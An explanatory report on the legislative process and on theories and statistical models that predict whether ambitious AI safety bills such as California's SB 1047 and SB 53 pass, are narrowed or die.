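# What Predicts Whether Ambitious AI Safety Legislation Survives the Legislative Process

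## How a bill moves from draft to law, and how to measure what is left of it

On 29 September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill on the same subject by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to Newsom's veto message (2024), SB 1047 covered both developers and the companies that supply them with computing power, and would have created a state board to oversee the models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety practices, gives them and the public a way to report dangerous incidents to the state, and protects employees who disclose serious risks (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Both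 bills concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually identify by the computation used to train them, the developer's revenue, or both.

The two Californian bills fit a pattern that predates AI. Ambitious bills to regulate hazardous technologies usually fail, and those that pass have usually been weakened along the way. The main predictors of the outcome are who supports a bill, when it is introduced and how it is drafted. To study these predictors, we first need to know where in the process bills fail and how to measure how much of a draft remains in the final law.

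### Who can stop a bill, and where

A veto point is a stage at which a person or body can stop a bill. A bill must get past every veto point to become law, and opponents need to stop it at only one, which gives an advantage to the status quo, the law that stays in force if nothing passes.

In the US Congress, the first veto point is a committee chair. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair picks which ones to consider, so a bill can fail without anyone voting against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the next steps for the bills the chair picks. The committee may hold a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments, which can replace the whole text, and then on whether to send the bill on. In the House of Representatives, majority-party leaders decide which bills reach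 the floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows no floor amendments but needs a two-thirds vote, or they can go through the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of thirteen seats and which decides what amendments members may offer. In the Senate, ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, even though final passage needs only a simple majority. The two chambers must then pass identical text, so either chamber, or a joint committee appointed to settle their differences, may change the bill again. The president can then sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber but rarely succeeds, so the president's objections tend to shape a bill well before it arrives for signature.

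US states use much the same stages, with some additions of their own. In California, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, an ordinary bill needs a committee majority, then 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly; one that spends money or takes effect at once needs 27 and 54. After the policy committee and before the floor vote, an appropriations committee can move bills to a "suspense file" and decide their fate later, out of public view. The news site CalMatters (2025) reported that the Assembly's committee sent 82 bills there in under two minutes during one week of April 2025. Based on past years, it expected a quarter to a third of the bills on file to die, most of them for reasons known only to lobbyists, lawmakers, some staff and the governor's policy team. The second house repeats these steps and typically amends the bill again, in which case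 the first house must vote on the changes. The governor normally has 12 days to sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. A two-thirds vote of both houses can override a veto, though the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, calls overrides extremely rare.

No governor or president can veto a European Union (EU) law, and the main hurdle comes earlier. A law starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on one text. A parliamentary committee appoints a member, called a rapporteur, to draft Parliament's position and lead the negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, Parliament can amend or reject the proposal by a simple majority at first reading, but needs the votes of 361 of its 720 members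 to do so at second reading. The Council of the EU notes that the proposal does not become law if the two institutions never agree.

Most of the bargaining happens in trilogues, informal meetings between negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission. In *Understanding trilogue*, Del Monte (2025) counted 973 of them in the 2019–2024 term, when the institutions adopted 86% of proposals at first reading. Parliament's committees adopted 187 negotiating mandates at first reading during that term. Other members challenged 20 of these before the full Parliament and lost every time. Parliament can still amend a finished deal when it votes on it, but this reopens the talks with the Council.

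### Why moderate hurdles make a high one

Few of these stages look difficult on their own, but a bill must pass all of them. Suppose a bill faces five stages (a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers, then a governor) and has a 70% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With a 90% chance at each stage it would be 59%, and with a 50% chance, 3%. If the sponsor wins over the governor, and that stage alone goes from 70% to 90%, the bill's overall chance rises only from 17% to 22%.

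The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of clearing a stage *given that the bill has cleared the ones before*. In practice those later chances are often higher. A bill that gets through its first committee because the party leadership wants it will probably find the floor vote easier too. If its chance is 70% at the first stage and 90% at each of the four later ones, its overall chance is 46%. Repeated attempts also improve the odds. A sponsor who could try every stage twice, with a fresh 70% chance each time, would clear any one of them 91% of the time and all five 62% of the time. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) made a related criticism of a well-known model that multiplied together the chances of each approval a government programme needs, concluding that its bleak result depended on its assumptions and that its probabilities had no empirical basis.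 The 70% used here has no empirical basis either, so the arithmetic helps explain why even bills with decent support normally fail, but it can't be used to estimate a real bill's chances.

Sponsors may make concessions because a weaker bill can have a higher expected benefit. In *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, Zeckhauser (1981) proposed ranking policies by their probability of passage multiplied by their benefit if passed. A strong bill worth 100 units with a 17% chance of passing has an expected benefit of 17, while a weaker bill worth 40 units with a 60% chance has an expected benefit of 24, so the weaker bill ranks higher.

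Zeckhauser also multiplied by the chance that an agency carries out the law and the chance that it survives in court, and pointed out that a bill more likely to pass may be less likely to take effect. Suppose the weaker bill won its votes by leaving its duties vague, so that an agency would carry it out only half the time, compared with nine times in ten for the strong bill. The weaker bill's figure is then 12 and the strong bill's is about 15, which reverses their ranking.

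The ranking can also change if sponsors get a second attempt. In Zeckhauser's model, a sponsor with only one try does best with the bill that has the highest expected benefit, but one who can return soon and easily after a defeat does better to try the more valuable bill first and hold the modest one in reserve. This assumes that losing the first fight doesn't change the odds in the second, which is doubtful, because a defeat might harden the opposition or make the next bill look reasonable.

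### Three outcomes, and what a count of laws leaves out

A bill can die, pass narrowed or pass largely intact. A bill is narrowed when a later version covers fewer parties, requires less, weakens enforcement, takes effect later or leaves less room for other laws. Almost every law changes before it passes, so "largely intact" has to allow for small losses. A workable test is whether the main duty still applies, with real enforcement, to most of the activity the first version targeted.

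The outcome also depends on whether one tracks a single bill or the proposal behind it. SB 1047 died, but a narrower version of California's proposal to regulate frontier AI passed a year later under another number. The US strip-mining law of 1977, one of Zeckhauser's cases, was the fourth attempt. It passed after its sponsors limited it to coal, which ended the copper industry's opposition. A record of individual bills would list several failures and one success without showing that the failed bills were earlier drafts of the law that passed.

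A bill is enacted when it becomes law, after every required vote and signature. Enactments are easy to count, but the count is misleading because a law stripped of its main provisions counts as much as a strong one, and the effects of failed bills don't count at all. For example, a proposed US tax on lead in petrol died in committee in 1970 after the petroleum industry gave assurances that it would reduce the lead itself.

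It also misses proposals that become law inside other bills. In the 1960s Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a motor vehicle safety bill that stalled in committee. The committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, then put much of its language into his own bill, which became the traffic safety act of 1966. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) calls such bills hitchhikers and looks for them by comparing the texts of bills across two decades. According to the researchers' summary, LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, hitchhikers make up about half of all bills that become law. The bill that carries a proposal may have started on an unrelated subject. The one that became the Affordable Care Act, the 900-page health insurance law, began as seven pages on mortgage assistance for service personnel. *Crediting Invisible Work* (Eatough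 and Preece, 2025) likewise argues that measures based on sponsorship and passage neglect much of modern lawmaking.

The base rate is the share of all comparable bills that become law, and it serves as a starting estimate for any one of them. The usual figure for Congress is about 300 laws from 10,000 bills, or 3%. If those 300 are only the bills that passed under their own numbers, adding those enacted as part of other bills roughly doubles the rate. The rate also depends on which bills are treated as comparable. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill that nobody expects to pass, whereas in the EU the Commission has already selected what it proposes, so a higher passage rate there wouldn't by itself mean that ambitious ideas fare better.

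### Comparing the first version with the last

EU negotiators work from a "four-column document", with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. A similar table can be used to judge a finished law, with rows fixed in advance for who is covered, what they must do, how the law is enforced, when it applies and which other laws it displaces. The last row mostly covers preemption, where a higher level of government blocks or overrides the laws of a lower one.

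Imagine a state bill on delivery drones.

| Feature | As introduced | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Operators with at least 10 drones | Operators with at least 200 drones |
| What they must do | Pay an outside engineer to inspect the fleet every year | Publish their own safety plan; report crashes within three days |
| How it is enforced | Fines up to $50,000; injured people may sue | Fines up to $10,000; only the attorney general may act |
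| When it applies | Six months after signature | Two years after signature |
| Which other laws it displaces | None; towns may set stricter rules | All town rules on drone safety |

This bill was narrower on all five features when it passed, even though it had gained a duty to report crashes. How much it narrowed is harder to tell from the table. The coverage threshold in the first row, the number at which a law starts to apply, rose twentyfold. Suppose the state has 60 operators with ten or more drones, flying 6,000 in total, and only the six largest, which fly 4,500 of them, meet the new threshold. The final law then exempts nine in ten of those operators but still covers three-quarters of their drones. Which fraction matters depends on whether the danger comes from big fleets or careless small ones.

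The last row can outweigh the rest. If the state's largest city already required yearly outside inspections, the new law abolishes them and leaves people there with less protection than before, so it would be a mistake to add the rows into a single score. A bill that keeps all its original duties but loses its enforcement can also be worth very little.

Narrowing a bill can also improve it. Suppose the drone bill's first draft defined "drone" so loosely that a school with ten toy quadcopters needed an engineer. An amendment exempting toys would fix that by reducing the bill's coverage. Something similar happened to SB 1047. Its first version included perjury penalties, which Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, considered arguably extraneous. It also used unfamiliar legal language that could have reached far into open models, which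 outside developers can download and adapt. Legislators later added a duty of "reasonable care", a standard that courts have long applied, and supporters maintained that the amendments had largely settled the open-source worries. Newsom still vetoed the bill. Whether an amendment repairs a bill or weakens it depends on whether it gives up anything the bill was meant to achieve, and people who disagree about the bill will often disagree about that.

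Another weakness of comparing two texts is that political strategy has already shaped the first one. Some sponsors ask for more than they expect to get. Others cut a bill down before introducing it because they know what the chair or the governor will refuse, and the public versions don't show those cuts. Comparing only the first and last versions can also miss provisions that were added and later removed. In July 2025, for example, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to SB 53, then removed it before the final text.

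### Why failures belong in the sample

Zeckhauser reviewed ten US environmental proposals from 1970 to mid-1977, including some that failed. Every bill that passed softened its costs in some way, such as by sending grants to places that stood to lose, phasing duties in slowly, or leaving it unclear who would pay. But the failed proposals had softened their costs too. The lead tax had a phase-in for small refiners, and the 1976 strip-mining bills already had extended deadlines and looser geographical limits when the House Rules Committee blocked them. Zeckhauser could therefore claim only that, on average, less effort had gone into softening the costs of the failed proposals. This is a weaker finding than the successful bills alone might suggest, but a more believable one, though it rests on a handful of failed bills and no numerical measure of effort.

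It is easy to make the same mistake with recent AI bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that the heaviest state proposals on frontier AI failed, while modest ones close to industry practice became law. It rightly includes a failed bill, but SB 1047 is the only one of its six state bills that had been defeated. Illinois also approved a bill that kept a firm requirement to use outside evaluators, which California and New York had both dropped.

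Adding well-known failures solves only part of the problem. Bills become famous by getting far and provoking a fight, so lobbying and public argument will look more decisive in famous cases than they are in general. Well-known failures are also more likely to have a public explanation. Newsom published his reasons for vetoing SB 1047, but a bill that dies on the suspense file, or that a committee chair never schedules, may leave no public reason.

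## What theories of lawmaking and lobbying predict

When the public record doesn't explain why a bill failed, theories of lawmaking offer general explanations that researchers can test. Some theories focus on the people whose consent a bill needs, while others focus on the groups that organise to support or oppose it, or on its timing.

### How far a reluctant voter lets a bill move

Spatial models place policies and politicians on a line. Each politician has a preferred point and picks whichever of two policies is closer to it. Suppose the line runs from 0 (no regulation of frontier AI) to 10 (very strict regulation). The status quo is 0 and the sponsor wants 10. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, wants 6. If a simple majority were enough, a bill at 6 would pass.

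Majority support often isn't enough to pass a bill. Ending debate in the US Senate takes 60 votes, so if we line up senators by how much regulation they want, the 41st from the low end has the deciding vote. Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* builds a theory of Congress around such pivotal voters, whose support lets a bill survive a filibuster (an attempt to block it by prolonging debate) or a veto. California's governor has a similar role.

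If the pivotal voter prefers 2 and the status quo is 0, that voter will accept a bill no higher than 4, which is as far from 2 as the status quo is. In Krehbiel's model, the median legislator makes the proposal. That legislator prefers 6 but settles for 4, and the sponsor's preference for 10 has no effect on the outcome.

The bill could also end lower, at 2, if the pivotal voter chaired the committee and could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The median legislator would accept that offer as better than nothing. Brady and Volden's *Revolving Gridlock* therefore predicts an outcome between 2 and 4 in this example, depending on bargaining and control of the agenda. Nyhan (2009), in *A gridlock model of the Senate stimulus vote*, placed that year's economic stimulus law at the upper end of such a range. The Democrats held 58 seats and needed 60 votes, and they seem to have moved the bill as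 far as the pivotal senator would accept.

What can pass depends on the status quo as well as on legislators' preferences. If a voluntary scheme has already moved the status quo from 0 to 1, the pivotal voter at 2 accepts nothing above 3. If the status quo is already 2 or more, that voter blocks any increase. More generally, Magazinnik writes in *Introduction to the American Political Process* that a more extreme status quo permits a larger change. This is a problem for sponsors who hope to pass a weak law and strengthen it later. Once the bill at 4 becomes the status quo, the pivotal voter will block anything stronger.

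The status quo can also drift, because a law's effects can change while its text stays the same. In 1977 Congress voted to raise the minimum wage in stages from $2.30 to $3.35 an hour, and then left it alone for over a decade. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end debate on a further increase, but 60 votes were required. According to Brady and Volden, inflation eventually cut the value of $3.35 so far that enough legislators wanted a change, and the deadlock ended under a Republican president. An AI law could drift in the same way if AI systems became much more dangerous.

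*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) extended this reasoning to other countries. A veto player is any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change gets harder as the number of veto players grows or their views move further apart, but adding one whose views lie between those of the others makes it no harder. For example, if a bill must already satisfy people at 2 and 6 on a policy scale, also needing the agreement of someone at 4 doesn't make it harder to pass. The earlier calculation, which multiplied a 70% chance for each stage, therefore exaggerates the difficulty when people with similar views control several stages.

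### What happens if the bill fails

So far, blocking the bill has meant keeping the status quo. Suppose instead that its supporters have a ballot measure that would set policy at 9, and everyone expects it to pass. Blocking the bill would then lead to a policy of 9, which is 7 points from the pivotal voter's preferred policy. A bill at 6 is only 4 points away, so the pivotal voter accepts it and the median legislator gets exactly the policy they prefer, even though nobody's views on regulation have changed.

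The threat can work even if the measure might lose. Suppose people mind each extra point of distance equally and the measure has a 50% chance of passing. Blocking the bill then leaves the pivotal voter an average of 4.5 points from their preferred policy (half of 7 plus half of 2), which is worse than the 4 points of a bill at 6. If the measure's backers want 10, they would end up 5.5 points away on average without the bill, so they also prefer the bill, which is 4 points away. But if the measure's chance of passing rises above two-thirds, they do better by refusing the deal. California's legislature passed its 2018 privacy act under this kind of threat.

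Some evidence suggests that the fallback matters. *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* (Gerber, 1996) found that state laws on parental consent for teenage abortions tracked the median voter's view more closely where citizens could put measures on the ballot. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, studied school budgets in Oregon. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to very low spending or none. After a reform guaranteed at least the previous year's amount, districts could use the threat of very low spending less effectively to win approval for large budgets.

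A ballot measure can also prevent a bill from passing. Boehmke, Osborn and Schilling (2015), in *How partisan gridlock in state legislatures encourages the use of citizen initiatives*, point out that a pivotal legislator may prefer the measure to any bill on offer. If the rules also require someone at 9 to consent, that person will block the bill at 6 and wait for the election.

Magazinnik lists several things these models leave out, including parties, interest groups, local spending projects and any disagreement that doesn't fit on a single line. The simple version is also hard to reconcile with vetoes. If legislators knew exactly what the governor would accept, they would send up a bill like SB 1047 only if they wanted it vetoed. The central prediction, that Congress passes fewer major laws when its pivotal voters are further apart, has mixed statistical support. Gray and Jenkins (2017),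 in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, note that earlier tests gave it little support. They found the predicted pattern among ideological laws but the opposite among the rest. How well the model fits AI bills may therefore depend on whether AI safety becomes a left–right issue.

### Who organises for and against a bill

A legislator's policy position partly reflects who has contacted them. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, restated a 1965 theory about why some groups with a shared interest organise and others don't. Suppose a bill would cost five AI developers $20 million each, and a $10 million campaign would defeat it. Any one of the developers would profit by paying for the whole campaign. Suppose the bill would also give a million residents $100 worth of safety each. Their total stake is also $100 million, but none of them will pay $10 million, and one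 resident's $10 donation won't change the result. Each resident gets the benefit anyway if the others pay, so a self-interested resident contributes nothing.

Large groups can overcome this with selective incentives, which reward individuals who contribute or penalize those who don't. A professional association, for example, may offer its members journals, referrals or insurance. Future victims of an AI accident have no similar incentives, and they don't know who they are. But Olson's logic assumes self-interest, and people do give money and time to causes that won't benefit them. It also assumes that members of a small group want the same thing, but a developer that already publishes its safety plans has less reason to fight a law requiring publication than one that doesn't.

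Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) developed a related account of how a policy's costs and benefits shape the politics around it. The examples in this version come from a Stanford Graduate School of Business handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes |
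| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: river and harbour works | Majoritarian politics: welfare increases |

A frontier AI bill looks like an example of entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers pay for the tests, reports and possible fines while nearly everyone benefits from the lower risk. Such a bill starts at a disadvantage and usually needs an "entrepreneur", a politician or activist who can rouse an unorganised public.

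Both parts of that classification are open to dispute. Opponents can argue that the costs spread well beyond the few developers the bill covers. If legal risk discouraged developers from releasing open models, the startups and researchers who build on them would also be harmed, which would push the bill towards majoritarian politics. Other critics doubt that the benefits are so widely shared. A large developer with a safety team might welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and firms that sell audits would gain customers. The bill would then fit client politics, or interest group politics if the rivals also organised. A high coverage threshold weakens the argument about smaller rivals by exempting them, but it does little to address the concern about open models if the largest developers are the ones releasing them.

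Cameron's textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes the more basic objection that politics helps decide who bears the costs and who gets the benefits, so their distribution can't be an independent cause. Cameron instead sorts issues by whether supporters and opponents have effective organisations. By that test, an AI bill backed by well-funded advocacy groups counts as interest group politics, even if its benefits go to everyone. This approach is easier to apply to a real fight but less useful for forecasting one, because an analyst must wait to see who organises.

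### What lobbyists do for legislators

Many studies have found that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. This is hard to square with the common view that lobbyists trade campaign money for votes, or with the view that they use information legislators lack to change their minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that both views miss most of what lobbyists do, because either would lead us to expect lobbyists to concentrate on undecided legislators.

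The sums also seem too small to buy votes. In one study that Hall and Deardorff review, farm groups apparently won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180. And neither side could enforce a deal to trade money for votes if the other broke it.

Hall and Deardorff argue instead that lobbyists help their allies do more. Legislators have little time for each of the many issues they care about, while a lobbyist can focus on one, supplying research, drafting amendments, counting votes and planning tactics. Suppose an office has 100 hours and spends 20 of them on an AI bill. If a lobbyist saves the office ten hours and it divides them in the same proportions, the bill gets only two more. An office that already spends 60 hours on the bill would give it six, so lobbyists gain the most by helping their strongest allies. Help has a larger effect when it matches the office's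 own effort. A lobbyist who adds an hour of work for every hour the office spends on the bill doubles the work done on it, even if the office never moves any time from other issues.

In a rival theory that Lerner (2020) describes in *Informational Lobbying*, lobbyists visit allies to counter opponents who might win those allies over. Hall and Deardorff reply that lobbyists would then still concentrate on undecided legislators and would visit only the allies who were wavering. They do expect lobbyists to pursue undecided legislators when the legislator cares little about the issue, a public vote will settle it, and the result is in doubt, but they think this combination is uncommon.

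If lobbying works mainly by helping sympathetic legislators do their work, roll-call votes are a poor measure of its influence. An industry might weaken a bill by helping a friendly committee chair write a better amendment, without changing anyone's vote. Advocacy groups can also provide expertise without making campaign donations, but groups that can pay for more expertise still have an advantage. Estimating how much lobbying money changes outcomes is a separate task that requires spending records.

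### When a bill gets its chance

None of this explains why a proposal that has stalled for years suddenly passes. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because of new statistics or a focusing event, such as an accident or scandal. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organised groups. A major change becomes likely when the three streams meet and someone links a ready proposal to an urgent problem. These openings usually close quickly, so people who already have a bill drafted have an advantage.

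Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy on a subject can barely change for decades and then change abruptly, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. During the stable years, a small circle of officials and interested groups controls policy, helped by the subject's favourable public image. Critics break that control by changing the image or by taking the issue to another committee, court or level of government. New attention then draws in more participants, who bring more attention. In one of their main cases, US civilian nuclear power, supporters lost control as the public came to associate it with danger instead of cheap energy.

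The spatial model can describe such a moment but can't predict it. Suppose an accident moves the pivotal voter from 2 to 4. That voter now accepts anything up to 8, so the median legislator, who prefers 6, can pass a law at 6. When the alarm fades and the pivotal voter returns to 2, the law stays because the median legislator won't vote to weaken it. But if the alarm had also raised the median legislator's preference from 4 to 6, a majority would want a weaker law once that preference fell back, and the law's defenders would need enough votes to block the change.

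There are other reasons to expect laws passed in a crisis to shrink. Legislators in a hurry have less time to find serious mistakes. In 1986 both chambers of Congress unanimously passed a law requiring the removal of asbestos from schools, although *Four Pathways of Power* (Conlan, Beam and Posner, 2002) notes that the science behind it was incomplete. Under Olson's theory, the public also tends to lose interest after a crisis, while the regulated firms keep their lobbyists and can press for delays and exemptions.

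### Predictions to test

The first three of these predictions concern coalitions, the next three timing and the last three drafting.

1. Winning over the person whose consent a bill lacks should help more than adding supporters who already agree. Olson and Wilson would look first at organised groups, so a split among AI developers should matter even before any legislator moves.
2. Bills that impose costs on a few firms should fail more often when no organised group supports them. If well-organised backing makes no difference, Cameron's version of the table is wrong.
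3. Lobbyists should spend most of their time with firm allies, who should then offer more amendments and do more work on the bill. Theories of purchase and persuasion predict more contact with undecided legislators, and more changed votes.
4. Strong bills should pass more often after an election changes the pivotal voter, or when blocking them would lead to something opponents like less. Kingdon would also expect success when a problem becomes urgent and a proposal is ready.
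5. A crisis should produce stronger law. The theories differ on whether it lasts: the spatial model predicts that it will if its defenders can still block a cut, while Olson's theory suggests that organised firms will wear it down once the public loses interest.
6. A weak first law should make a stronger second one harder to pass, according to the spatial model. Cameron's chapter allows for the opposite, because a new policy can create new politics around it.
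7. Concessions should help only if they matter to someone whose consent the bill needs. If sponsors make large concessions to other people and the bill's chances improve anyway, the simple spatial model is missing something.
8. Raising a coverage threshold should reduce opposition by exempting smaller firms. Olson's theory suggests a limit to this, since the few large firms that remain are the ones best able to organise.
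9. Duties close to what developers already do should pass more easily than new ones. But if voluntary practice has already satisfied the pivotal voter, even a small additional duty should fail.

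## Statistical models that predict which bills pass

Theories of lawmaking suggest which bills should do better than others, but not by how much. To estimate these differences, researchers have fitted statistical models to tens of thousands of past bills, including the many that died without a vote or an explanation.

### Forecasts for 68,863 bills in Congress

*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) studied 68,863 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 (about 4%) became law. Nay forecast which bills in each two-year Congress would become law, using models trained only on earlier Congresses.

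The text model represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, so words with similar meanings have similar numbers. Nay trained one version on bills that became law and another on bills that failed. To estimate the probability of enactment from each sentence of a new bill, Nay compared how well the two versions predicted its wording and combined the result with the share of past bills from that chamber that had passed. The bill's forecast was the average of these probabilities.

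A second model uses context: the sponsor's party, region, terms in Congress and committee positions, the number of cosponsors (members who formally add their names to a bill), and the bill's subject, length, chamber and date. A third combines text and context.

Since 96% of the bills failed, a model that always predicted failure would be right 96% of the time without identifying any of the bills that passed. Nay therefore used other measures, including the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bill that passed than to a randomly chosen bill that failed. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

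| Information used | AUC, first version of the bill | AUC, latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Context only | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Text and context | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Even a score of 0.85 leaves a lot of doubt about any one bill. If 40 of 1,000 bills will pass, a model with about that score might flag 30 of those 40, along with 192 of the 960 that will fail. Only about one in seven flagged bills would become law.

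When a bill is new, its context predicts passage better than its text does, and adding the text raises the score only from 0.83 to 0.85. Drafting may still matter more than this small gain suggests, because the model works from vocabulary and doesn't measure whether a liability clause is fair or a definition is too broad.

Among the context variables, having a sponsor in the majority party raised a bill's forecast a lot, especially at introduction. Forecasts also rose with the number of terms the sponsor had served and the number of cosponsors. Nay warns that these aren't causal estimates. As LegBranch explains, committee leaders by convention sponsor the bills that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defence authorisation, so part of their success comes from which bills they sponsor. Cosponsors may also sign up because a bill already looks likely to pass. Recruiting a senior member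 to sponsor an AI bill would therefore probably help it less than the model implies.

### Why the later forecasts look so good

Longer bills had lower forecasts among texts as introduced but higher forecasts among the latest versions, probably because bills grow as they advance. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, found that 62% of the bills enacted in the 2009–2010 Congress were longer when enacted than when introduced. A long late version is therefore a sign that a bill has already advanced, and a sponsor can't improve a new bill's chances by padding it.

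The same problem inflates the overall jump from 0.85 to 0.96. For 87% of the bills, the latest version was still the first one, because they never got any further. Suppose that all 2,513 enacted bills were among the other 13%. Ranking bills only by whether they had a newer version would then place every enacted bill above about 90% of the failed ones and tie it with the rest, which gives an AUC of 0.95. Nay's model didn't have this information as a variable, but it may have inferred it from the wording. For example, a bill's heading changes from "A Bill" to "An Act" once a chamber passes it, and Nay removed only formatting and capital letters before training. The 0.96 is useful to someone following bills that are already moving, but the 0.85 is more relevant to a sponsor deciding what to introduce.

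Nay's most prominent example is the Affordable Care Act. The model put its chance of passing at 0.23 on introduction and 0.60 in its latest version, compared with 0.05 from the base rate alone. These forecasts are for different proposals under the same bill number, because the first text was still the mortgage bill for service members, so the increase doesn't show that health reform became more likely to pass. The forecast for the 2009 stimulus bill, which was about the stimulus from the start, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55.

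### Most bills die before anyone votes on them

*Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) examines only the committee stage. Of the 51,762 bills in its dataset, all introduced in the House of Representatives from 1993 to 2010, 13.2% survived committee. Nearly 90% of the bills that a committee recommends pass a floor vote, so the committee is by far the bigger obstacle. In every Congress in the dataset except the last, majority-party bills survived committee at more than twice the rate of minority-party bills.

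Models of floor votes don't cover this stage. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025), for instance, models how individual members will vote, and 12 of the 13 bills in one of its analyses passed the House. Such a model might help a sponsor find members willing to break with their party, but only once a bill has got far enough for their votes to matter.

Yano and colleagues trained their models on the earlier bills and tested them on the 6,571 from 2009–2010. Predicting that every bill would die was wrong 12.6% of the time. Facts about the sponsor and committee cut the error to 11.8%, and adding the bills' text cut it to 9.6%. The gain was small partly because few bills survive, which left little error to remove. Of the 828 bills that survived, the model without text found 119, while the full model found 314 and missed 514.

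They also used the text to test different ideas about how committees decide. Sorting bills by importance and urgency barely improved the forecasts. Estimating how committee members would vote from their votes on similar bills worked better. An estimate for the chair alone gave an error of 10.8%, compared with 10.9% for the whole committee. This fits the view that the chair's consent matters most, though the difference is tiny. Giving the model the words in the bill worked better still, with an error of 9.8%.

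Many of the words that predicted survival seem to come from minor bills, such as those naming federal buildings or transferring local land. Words that predicted failure included tax terms and words like "energy" and "security", which may indicate bills that members introduce to show concern about an issue without expecting them to pass. The models are therefore less informative about ambitious legislation, because a model can score well by separating minor bills from serious proposals and still be poor at ranking the serious proposals against each other.

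### State legislatures pass far more of their bills

*How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) puts the average share of state bills that become law at over 30%, compared with under 5% in Congress. Its models predict whether a bill reaches an earlier stage called floor action, which means passing the first chamber or at least getting a recorded vote there. Among about a million bills from all 50 states and Washington, DC, an average of 41% got that far. The share was below 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts and about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas.

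A forecaster should therefore start from the passage rate in the bill's state. That rate covers bills on every subject, including routine budget measures, and AI bills may pass much more or less often. A rate for all state AI bills would also be an imperfect guide, because it would mix bills that set up a study group with bills that impose duties on frontier developers. There are still too few bills imposing such duties to calculate a reliable rate for them alone.

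Guessing the more common outcome in each state was right 68% of the time. A model using only the bill's title and short description, about 35 words in total, was right 73% of the time, and one using only facts about the sponsors was right 76% of the time. Combining these with details of the committee and the bill raised accuracy to 86%. Adding later events, such as amendments and committee decisions, raised it to 94%, but by then many of the bills had visibly moved forward. Eidelman and colleagues tested their models by holding out a tenth of the data at a time. Nay predicted future sessions from past ones, which is harder, so the 86% may be somewhat higher than their model would achieve on future sessions.

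The predictors of success also vary by state. In Wisconsin, which has strong parties, membership in the majority party was the most important sponsor variable, while in Texas it was among the least important. Having sponsors from both parties ranked in the top five in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi, but below 200th in Minnesota and Pennsylvania. A later working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, a research group, covered 401,720 bills in 43 states and found that bipartisanship was generally associated with success. This may be partly because uncontroversial bills attract sponsors from both parties more easily. Weakening an AI bill to gain a cosponsor from the other party may do little for its chances in a state where the majority's leaders decide which bills pass.

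### Language models and AI bills

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested large language models on 99 AI bills with known outcomes, of which 38 had passed and 61 had failed. They scored each model by averaging the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills it predicted correctly. A model given only the bill's text scored 0.80, while a simple rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. Adding a record of earlier events raised the model's score to 0.89, but with so few bills, two or three more correct answers could account for its lead over the simple rule. The 38 out of 99 should not be read as a passage rate for AI bills, because the records of how the researchers chose the bills are incomplete.

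A version that combined the work of several AI agents scored 0.96, but it used models trained after 64% of the bills, so their training data may have included the outcomes. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, call this training leakage. A test on past cases measures forecasting ability only if the training data and the test cases don't overlap.

The main models in the study, which included GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, were well behind the best available in 2026, and a stronger model might extract more information from a bill's text. But a newer model's training data may also include the outcomes of more bills. The cleanest test would be to record forecasts for pending bills and wait for the results.

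### When a bill dies but its provisions survive

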